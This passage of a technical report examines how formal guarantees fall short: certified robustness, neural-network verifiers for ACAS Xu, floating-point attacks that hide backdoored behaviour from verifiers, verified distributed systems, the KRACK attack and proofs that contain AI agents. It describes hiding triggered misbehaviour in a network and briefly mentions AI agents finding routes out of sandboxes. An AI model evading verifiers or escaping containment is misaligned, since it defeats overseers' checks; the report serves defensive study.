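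They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only dataset for which anyone had built classifiers with large robust regions. One network, trained with CROWN-IBP, had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. This radius allows every pixel to change by up to 102 of the 255 levels, so a black pixel can become grey enough to draw a faint bar on a 1 and make it a 7. The radius is close to the limit of 0.5, where every ball would contain the same uniformly grey picture and no classifier could hold certificates for two different digits.

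Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter 100 pictures of digits, moving each one towards a similar-looking example of a different digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and agreed almost perfectly on the untouched ones. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the hand-made ones.

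The certified network gave the original label to 96% of the program's pictures, so its labels were as stable as certified. But they matched the human labels on only 60% of those pictures (63% in another passage of the paper) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, which is about as good as guessing among ten digits. Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the defence, though they add that the proof is mathematically correct. In this report's terms it is an exploit, because the certificates were true and the mistake was to treat 87% certified accuracy as 87% accuracy under attack.

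Some of the program's pictures at radius 0.4 changed people's minds about the correct label. On those pictures, an ordinary network with no defence agreed with the new human label 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Adversarial training with larger radii also made the problem worse.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a simple example of how such a classifier can arise. Suppose it first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to one extreme or the other, so small changes disappear and the classifier is very robust. But it also erases any stroke fainter than 0.5, so a person may see a 4 where the classifier receives the same black and white picture as for a 1.

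Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are unusually uniform. They are centred and straightened, with hardly any greys, so crude features can predict the right label even if they don't define the digit. For example, Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4. A classifier that relies on such features can get both a high test score and large certificates.

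This failure is currently less of a concern for large photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 distance of 19, while the largest radius in the certified accuracy figures above is 3.0. Small objects are an exception, since covering one changes few pixels. The failure may be a more immediate concern for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of up to 25 levels per colour value reliably fooled human labellers, and some researchers are trying to make CIFAR-10 classifiers robust to changes of 32 levels.

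### Why no simple distance avoids both failures

A smaller ball leaves more harmless changes uncovered, and a larger one includes more pictures whose correct label is different. With pixel distance, both problems can occur at the same radius. Random noise at the same distance as the pineapple was imperceptible, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so a good classifier should ignore it. But a classifier that gives one answer throughout a ball of radius 19 must also ignore the pineapple. That ball is still too small to cover the harmless shift in the earlier example, where moving the edge between a black and a white area by one pixel changed the picture by 25.9.

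A better distance would place every picture nearer to those with the same correct label than to any with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, someone could store one example of each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest example. Every goldfinch would be nearer to the stored goldfinch than to any other stored picture, so the labels would always be right, and a thousand stored pictures would be enough for ImageNet. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides a suitable distance, which is 0 if two pictures have the same label and 1 if they don't. A designer who had the ideal distance would therefore not need a certificate for an imperfect classifier.

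The proof leaves room for a distance that is better than pixel distance, though not for a perfect one that is easy to find. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes distances computed from the internal features of large image networks, which match human judgements of similarity much more closely than pixel distance does. But these networks are also open to adversarial examples, so an attacker can make two similar pictures seem far apart, or two different ones seem close. To address this, one research group built a distance with its own certificate from a network with a limited Lipschitz constant, but that certificate again covers only small changes to the pixels.

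### Whether certificates are worth having

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", because people may take the word "guarantee" at face value. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already defended certificates in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They describe robustness within a norm ball as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, since a change too small to see should not alter the answer, whatever else an attacker might do. They add that certificates for rotations and other transformations build on the same mathematics, and they doubt that anyone can define similarity of meaning formally. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

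Mangal and colleagues prove two theorems that seem to conflict with the attacks. Each theorem depends on an assumption, and the experiments show what happens when that assumption is false.

Their first theorem states that if a system answers only when it can certify a radius ε, no input it answers is an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker can't move a picture by more than ε, so the original lies inside the certified ball of the altered picture and gets the same label. In the GhostCert example, the picture moved by 4 and the certified radius was 1.23, so the original lay far outside the ball. To exclude this attack, the system would have to require a certified radius of 4. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that takes noise slightly above σ = 1, and the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues built for σ = 1 was right on only 44% of unaltered pictures. The theorem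 also counts an input as adversarial only if its label differs from the original's, so an answer can still be wrong if the original was mislabeled by the system.

Mangal and colleagues' second theorem states that accuracy under attack can't fall below certified accuracy. It assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball around every ordinary picture, and that pictures from different classes are at least 2ε apart. When these assumptions don't hold, accuracy under attack can be much lower than certified accuracy. The MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 87% but agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-made digits.

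They call these assumptions mild and cite evidence that the pictures in standard collections are far enough apart. This evidence only weakly supports the claim about correct labels. At a radius of 0.4, two digits count as far enough apart if a single pixel differs by 0.8, which is likely for almost any two digits of different classes. A large gap between collected pictures also doesn't show what people would see in the pictures in between.

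To give the protection Mangal and colleagues want, the certified radius must be at least as large as any change the attacker can make, and smaller than any change that alters the correct answer. The ImageNet certificates that Vo and colleagues spoofed had radii smaller than the changes the attacker could make, while the MNIST radii were large enough to include changes that alter the correct answer. Robustness can therefore fairly be called a "minimal requirement" only at radii where the correct answer stays the same. Even at those radii, training for robustness may make a network less accurate on other inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse on the digits the team had altered than an undefended network did. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than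 the undefended one.

The argument by Cullen and colleagues also has limits. They are right that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has altered the input, if the attacker can make changes of any size. They accept that the prediction stays the same if the defender knows a limit on the attacker's changes and has certified up to that limit. In practice such a limit is hard to establish, because the defender doesn't have the original picture for comparison. Their warning about false security is a prediction about how people will behave. They support it by comparison with differential privacy, where they see a risk of guarantees becoming advertising material, but they don't measure how users of certified classifiers behave. There may be little to measure so far, since Mangal and colleagues say that certified defences are not widely adopted.

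Cullen and colleagues suggest that the only signal users can rely on is a missing certificate. It is a reason for caution, but the user can't tell from it whether the picture was difficult or someone attacked it. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can make a system less useful by causing it to abstain, and the 84% abstention rate shows how often they may be able to do so.

Researchers are still working on larger certified regions. Hu and colleagues improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. This helps against an attacker who can't change an image by more than 1, but the smallest limit Vo and colleagues set for GhostCert was 2.

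## What a proof about a neural network leaves out

Neural-network verifiers are programs that can prove more kinds of properties than a robustness certificate covers, and over input regions of other shapes. Their proofs are sometimes wrong. Even when a proof is correct, the network may be only one part of the system that has to be safe, and the computer that runs it may not calculate exactly the function in the proof.

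### How a verifier proves a property

Researchers often test verifiers on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft electronics. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a verifier of the same name on these networks.

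Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

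One property that Katz and colleagues proved is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not answer "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it covers every input x with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and for each of them it requires

N_clear(x) > min(N_weak left(x), N_weak right(x), N_strong left(x), N_strong right(x)),

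where N_a(x) is the score for advice a. The first line is the covered region and the second is the specification.

To prove this, the verifier searches the region for a violation, meaning an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The property is true if the verifier can show that there is none. Each neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either on (it outputs z) or off (it outputs 0). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check for a violation. The search is hard because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states.

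Reluplex avoids trying them all. It starts with values that may break the max(0, z) rule and repairs them one neuron at a time. Only when the same neuron has needed five repairs does it split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for that neuron. For the property above, it took 52,080 splits and 7.8 hours to check 42 networks.

Most of the best verifiers now combine splitting with bounds like those used for robustness certificates. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and x lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval bounds put the sum between 0 and 2. If the verifier splits at x = 0, one neuron outputs 0 in each half, so the sum is at most 1, the true maximum.

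Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

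The property above gives less protection than it seems to. Two aircraft approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, only earlier advice could have kept them from passing within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

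The property also excludes only one of the five answers. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy it each time, even though the drone would fly almost straight ahead. Each answer changes the situation for the next one, but the property constrains each answer separately.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore checked the networks in a loop with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to try.

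Bak and Tran searched backwards from the near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. They worked out which states one second earlier could have led there, kept only those for which the networks would have given the necessary advice, and repeated this second by second. If they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on, they had found a complete flight that ends in a near collision. This usually took less than a minute. When they replayed the flights without rounding, the near collisions still happened.

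In one of these flights, the intruder approaches from behind and the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turns it back in. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the direction to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but the network treats them as opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

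Simulation rarely finds such cases. The designers originally tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size with random starting positions and speeds. A batch contained on average 17 near collisions (about one in 88,000 encounters) when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 (about one in 21 million) when the altitude difference was shrinking. In 150 million runs at equal altitude, the fastest drone in any near collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882. Random sampling and deliberate search differed in the same way with the noisy panda pictures.

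The usual measure of success compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many encounters, so a system can score well even if it causes new ones.

None of this contradicts the proofs by Katz and colleagues, which concern single outputs from single networks. The failures arise from the aircraft's motion and a long series of outputs.

Text classifiers can have a similar gap. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns networks that screen sentences, for example to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifiers check only the small network, and only within a box around the numbers for one sentence and some known rewordings of it. The language model may place a new rewording outside the box.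 Even within the boxes, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

### From the formula to the running program

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula about real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits. From 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) upwards, it has no room for odd numbers, so under the usual rounding rule 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order:

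(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

A neural network mostly computes long sums. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it can also change from one run to the next.

Careful verifiers allow for rounding by using intervals, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this is not enough. The interval always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the computer's result unless the computer adds in the same order as the verifier. In the example, a verifier that calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never has to round, so its interval contains only the number 1, while a computer that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ outputs 0. The paper shows that if a machine may add in any order, there are always sums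 and orders that give an output outside the verifier's interval. The verifier can't solve this by sorting the numbers by size, because the most extreme result may come from some other order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

To test this in practice, they hid unwanted behaviour in a classifier of handwritten digits by adding small parts whose output depends on the precision or order of the machine's arithmetic. Under certain conditions, these parts make the network give wrong labels. The network normally labels 98.11% of test pictures correctly, but only 0.11% when the hidden behaviour is active. One version, running on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% correctly when the software processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

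They then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the altered networks. The table also shows how many of eight combinations of software library, processor and batch size activated the order-dependent behaviour.

| What activates the hidden behaviour | Combinations that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | not part of this test | 10 of 10 |
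| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In a separate test, changing the precision activated the behaviour designed to depend on it. Nobody has seen the hardest version activate, so a verifier that misses it fails only in principle. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order of operations a complex machine might use. They attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, such as intervals that were wider than necessary.

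The attacker must be able to supply or alter the network and must know something about the machine that will run it. The threat is realistic if a company buys a network from outside and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when two scores are almost equal.

As with differential privacy, such an attack breaks the guarantee only if the supplier claimed that the guarantee covers the running program. The hardest version classifies digits normally in exact arithmetic, so a verifier's approval of it is correct for the formula.

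### When the verifier is wrong

In other cases the verifier declares a property true when it is false, so the guarantee itself is wrong rather than limited in what it covers.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network that causes numerical errors inside the verifier. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it fooled three of the eight configurations they could run it on. All three use a general-purpose optimisation program for part of the work, and the errors arise in that program.

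*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that an attacker doesn't always need to tamper with the network. Jia and Rinard trained image classifiers to be robust and used a verifier called MIPVerify to find pictures that it only just certified. Near such a picture, the running network's rounding errors can be enough to change the label. For several standard ways of running the network, they found pictures with a different label inside the ball that MIPVerify had certified as safe. These failures come partly from the difference between formula and program, but MIPVerify also rounds, so its answer isn't a reliable proof about the formula either. False results are easier to obtain if the attacker can also choose the network's design and weights, as Jia and Rinard showed with another verifier, CROWN.

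The same caution applies to the ACAS Xu proofs from 2017. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if it is too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness. But the three verifiers that settled all the ACAS Xu questions in 2026 agree with one another, even though they don't all use the same methods.

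On harder questions, often only one verifier reports a proof, and that result stands unless someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of questions about vision transformers, which classify images. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a remedy. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers on certain inputs and right answers on the inputs around them, so that the quick attacks most verifiers run first would not find the errors. A verifier that reports a proof for a region containing one of these 206 planted counterexamples must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Some of the test's designers had helped build α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026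 competitions.

In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition's main track received at least one penalty for an incorrect result. Verifiers receive penalties for false proofs, but also for correctly reporting a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. One newcomer received 955 penalties, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote its counterexamples. The winner received one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

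The competition still used the vision transformer questions from 2023. A verifier called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks, while the next best verifier reported 123. But the people who proposed the questions had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition results therefore can't show whether ACT's 77 additional proofs are correct.

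Even counterexamples have caused disputes. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the conditions, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the input region, and the organisers check its output with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this check also involves rounding, so the result can still depend on numerical details when an output is extremely close to the limit.

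### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The table shows how many questions α,β-CROWN settled in the 2026 competition, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
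| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each of its 18 questions concerns changes to a single picture, and some allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and their questions allow each colour value to change by only one level, but α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of these questions within the limit of 100 seconds each. The proposers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 questions had removed the easiest cases, so the verifier would settle a larger share of ordinary questions. None of the competition's networks is a large language model.

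Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but can still leave some questions about it unanswered. On six image classifiers trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds per question and left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered. For one of the six classifiers, it left 14% unanswered.

### Ways to narrow the gaps

Proofs can include the motion of the aircraft. Bak and Tran proved that their rounded version of the ACAS Xu system is safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The same system was unsafe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The proof doesn't apply to the original, unrounded networks, but designers could build the rounding into the aircraft, usually with a small loss in performance. The guarantee would still assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

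Another method reduces a question about a long sequence of steps to a question about a single step. Designers look for a set of states that are all safe and from which one step never leads outside the set. A system that starts in the set then stays safe for as long as it runs. An ordinary verifier can check both conditions if the controller and the equations of motion are combined into one network. The 2026 competition included 12 such questions, about control tasks with two to six state variables. The best verifiers settled all 12, and half of the claimed safe sets failed. These proofs assume that the equations of motion are correct. In a related set of questions about the stability of a small four-rotor aircraft, a small neural network trained to imitate the aircraft's motion represents that motion, so any proof applies to the imitation rather than to the aircraft itself.

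In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the result unless a sum overflows, because every number is stored as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Szász and colleagues mention it as a way to get proofs that hold for the running network, because the rounding error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard likewise suggest quantised networks, which use a small set of possible values. The developer then has to deploy that version and check that it is still accurate enough.

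Developers who keep floating-point arithmetic can verify the deployed build, meaning the exact combination of network, software and hardware that will run. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are reliable if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the machine. The machine must then always calculate the same way, so the guarantee may lapse if someone updates a library or changes how many inputs are processed together. Bak and Tran's method runs the network on every grid point instead of reasoning about its arithmetic, so if it runs the deployed build, the results include rounding inside the network. But a grid is practical only for networks that take a few input numbers, as in ACAS Xu, and not for the 150,528 in a photograph.

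These remedies still rely on a correct verifier. Having the verifier write out its proof can reduce that reliance, because a separate, simpler program can then check each step. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing tool of this kind works only with a particular verifier. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe them as a long-term goal.

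## Verified software that depends on unverified parts

A deployed neural network depends on ordinary software to load it, feed it data and act on its output. Researchers have been proving properties of ordinary software for much longer than of neural networks. The parts they verified have been very reliable, and most of the known failures come from the unverified parts around them.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

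*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent. In more than eight months, the researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols that coordinate the servers, though such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the interface code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, two in specifications and three in verification tools.

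One of the interface bugs was in Chapar, which is meant to ensure that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. In a test, one client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" in another place. The network then delivered the first client's "NA" message again, and the server overwrote "Request" with it, so a third client could read the reply but not the request. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the developers had proved the protocol correct on the assumption that no message arrives twice. But the interface code sent messages by UDP, a basic internet protocol that can duplicate or lose them. The developers replied, correctly, that Chapar is consistent as long as communication works as the proof assumes.

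One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so the servers have to recognise repeats. Otherwise, a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched off this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency doesn't include handling repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

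The most serious tool bug was also in IronFleet. Its build program ran the verifier on each file and checked the output for errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier first reported the errors found so far, usually none, and then printed a second message about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the first message, so it could accept any program, even one that asserted that false is true. This could easily happen, because the prover that came with IronFleet was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries and couldn't start. The developers have fixed both problems.

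Of these three bugs, only the one in the build program could have made a guarantee false. In Chapar an assumption failed, and in IronFleet the specification was weaker than users might expect.

One crash occurred in code generated from verified source. When one of Verdi's servers had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that lists the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof covered the list the function returns, but not the memory the function needs. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug.

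They also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems of the same type and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. But the protocol result is still good evidence that the proofs work. A mistake in verified code gets through only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it, while a mistake in interface code can get through without such a coincidence.

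Interface code and similar connecting parts usually amount to only a few hundred lines, so defenders can focus their search for bugs there, and so can attackers. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the unverified parts alone, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. In Verdi, the interface code didn't properly separate commands from the data in them, so a client could get the server to run several commands with a single request. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no interface bugs.

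### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Developers usually prove a large system correct one component at a time, under assumptions about everything around each component. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Component 1 guarantees G₁ if assumption A₁ holds, and component 2 guarantees G₂ if A₂ holds. The whole system is safe only if G₁ and G₂ together ensure safety and something else establishes A₁ and A₂.

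Suppose a company wants its software to spend at most $1,000 on a project. One component, the approver, checks requests and sends approvals to another, the payer, which transfers the money.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Its record of earlier approvals is complete | The approvals it sends total at most $1,000 |
| Payer | Approvals come only from the approver, and each arrives at most once | It pays out no more than the approver has approved |

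If both assumptions hold, the amount paid is at most the amount approved, which is at most $1,000. The company keeps the approver's record in a reliable database, and the approver signs its messages so that nobody else can send approvals. But nobody has established that each approval arrives at most once, and the network resends a message if the confirmation gets lost. If the approver sends approvals for $600 and $400, and the first arrives twice, the payer transfers $600 + $600 + $400 = $1,600. Both proofs are still correct, because the approvals did total $1,000 and the payer's guarantee didn't cover an approval that arrived twice.

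The company can number the approvals and have the payer ignore any number it has already seen. Each message then no longer has to arrive only once, but the payer must keep a record of the numbers. If that record is only in working memory, a restart erases it, and the payer will pay a repeated approval again. Storing the record on disk requires assumptions about how the disk behaves. Three of the 11 interface bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found involved disk operations. For example, one part of Verdi erased the old copy of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment would lose both.

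Two components can also rely on each other. If each is proved to behave well as long as the other does, both proofs are correct even when both components misbehave. Developers can avoid this by proving that both components start correctly, and that each takes its next step correctly if the other has behaved well up to that point.

### The Wi-Fi attack of 2017

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected all modern secured Wi-Fi networks at the time. WPA2 has two main parts. In the handshake, a device and an access point check that they both know the password and agree on a fresh key. The encryption then uses that key to protect the data. Their paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, points out that researchers had proved both parts secure, and that in more than a decade nobody had found an attack on the handshake apart from guessing passwords.

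The encryption proof assumed something that the handshake proof did not establish. The handshake guarantees that the key is secret. The encryption guarantees that the data is confidential if the key is secret and the device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. The packet number comes from a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one with each packet. But a device could install the same key more than once without violating the handshake's guarantee, and each time the counter went back to zero.

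Repeated packet numbers are dangerous because of how the encryption works. The device uses the key and the packet number to compute a stream of random-looking bits K, and combines it with the message M to get the encrypted message C = M ⊕ K, where ⊕ adds each pair of bits without carrying. If two messages use the same stream, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

The stream has cancelled out, so anyone who knows one of the messages can work out the other without ever learning the key.

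A device can reinstall its key by accident when a handshake message is lost to interference. This is usually harmless because nobody is there to exploit it. An attacker within radio range could force the reinstallation and then read data meant to be confidential.

The properties researchers had proved about the handshake stayed true during the attack. The key remained secret, the device and the access point still confirmed each other's identity, and the attacker couldn't forge handshake messages. The proof's model didn't include key installation, so the proof didn't cover a device installing the same key twice.

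The fault was in the standard, so a device that followed it correctly could still be vulnerable. Green (2017) reports in *Falling through the KRACKs* that Windows and Apple's iOS did not reinstall the key. Some Linux and Android devices had an additional flaw and replaced the key with an all-zero key. Green blames the standards body for developing the protocol in private meetings and for never describing the handshake formally.

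Green also thinks that nobody checked the two parts together because the number of possible cases grows exponentially. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a joint proof would have been easy and would have exposed the problem. Later work gives the commenter some support. Researchers built a model of WPA2 that includes repeated packet numbers, although they already knew which omission to repair. The attack appears in the model without the countermeasures, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures are in place.

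Updates prevented the original attack by making sure a device installed each key only once. But in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found other ways to cause reinstallation by combining different types of Wi-Fi messages. They concluded that the problem was harder to prevent than expected and called for a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard.

### Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries

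For a long time, proofs about software took years of expert work, so few developers could produce them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

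The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and looking for crashes. Each test is a small program that passes an input to a library. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). They cover every input under 64 MB, on a model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor. The test programs use only one thread, so they do one thing at a time.

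This is a much stronger result than any test could give. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so even years of testing can cover only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

But a real application may call functions that the test never uses, call them in a different order, or run several threads at once. A library can also fail without crashing. If it is supposed to check digital signatures but accepts a forged one, it still exits normally, so the property holds unless an assertion catches the mistake.

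Each proof also covers only one type of processor. The proofs are about compiled code, so the compiler doesn't have to be correct, but the same library compiled for another processor is a different program, and the proof doesn't carry over. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) notes that x86 processors are much more common in practice than RISC-V ones and harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which they believe is the first of its kind.

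### Proofs about an AI agent's permitted actions

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves limits on an AI agent's actions without assuming anything about how its AI model behaves. An agent is an AI model connected to software, called a framework, that carries out the model's decisions. The model picks an action from a fixed set of types, such as reading a file, and the framework either performs it or refuses. The proof replaces the model with a procedure that may return any action, and shows that the framework responds correctly to every one. The result therefore holds however capable the model is, and even if it is trying to deceive someone.

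They verified a small framework called PocketFlow, for an agent with four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, to use only the tools on an approved list, and to take only a limited number of steps. In symbols, the policy is a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state s before a step, the action a that the model requests, the effect e that the framework produces, and the state s′ afterwards. The theorem is that, for every possible sequence of actions, Π holds at every step.

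The proof compares the framework with a simpler, abstract version that satisfies the policy. Both start in matching states. Whatever the model requests, each step of the framework corresponds to a step of the abstract version that has a matching effect and leads to a matching state. A refused action counts as a step with no effect. The two therefore match for as long as they run, so the framework satisfies the policy too.

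All of this depends on a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which requires every effect the agent can have on the outside world to pass through the checked interface. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, or use a bug in the operating system, it can do things the theorem doesn't cover. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, but the Claude incidents showed that a sandbox can also have an open route to the outside.

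The strength of the guarantee also depends on how restrictive the list of actions is. If the agent may run any command on the computer, the framework can prove that the agent used the command tool, but not that the command was harmless. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that four types of action are few and that larger frameworks may need dozens. The policy can't cover truthfulness either, so an agent allowed to send messages can send false ones.

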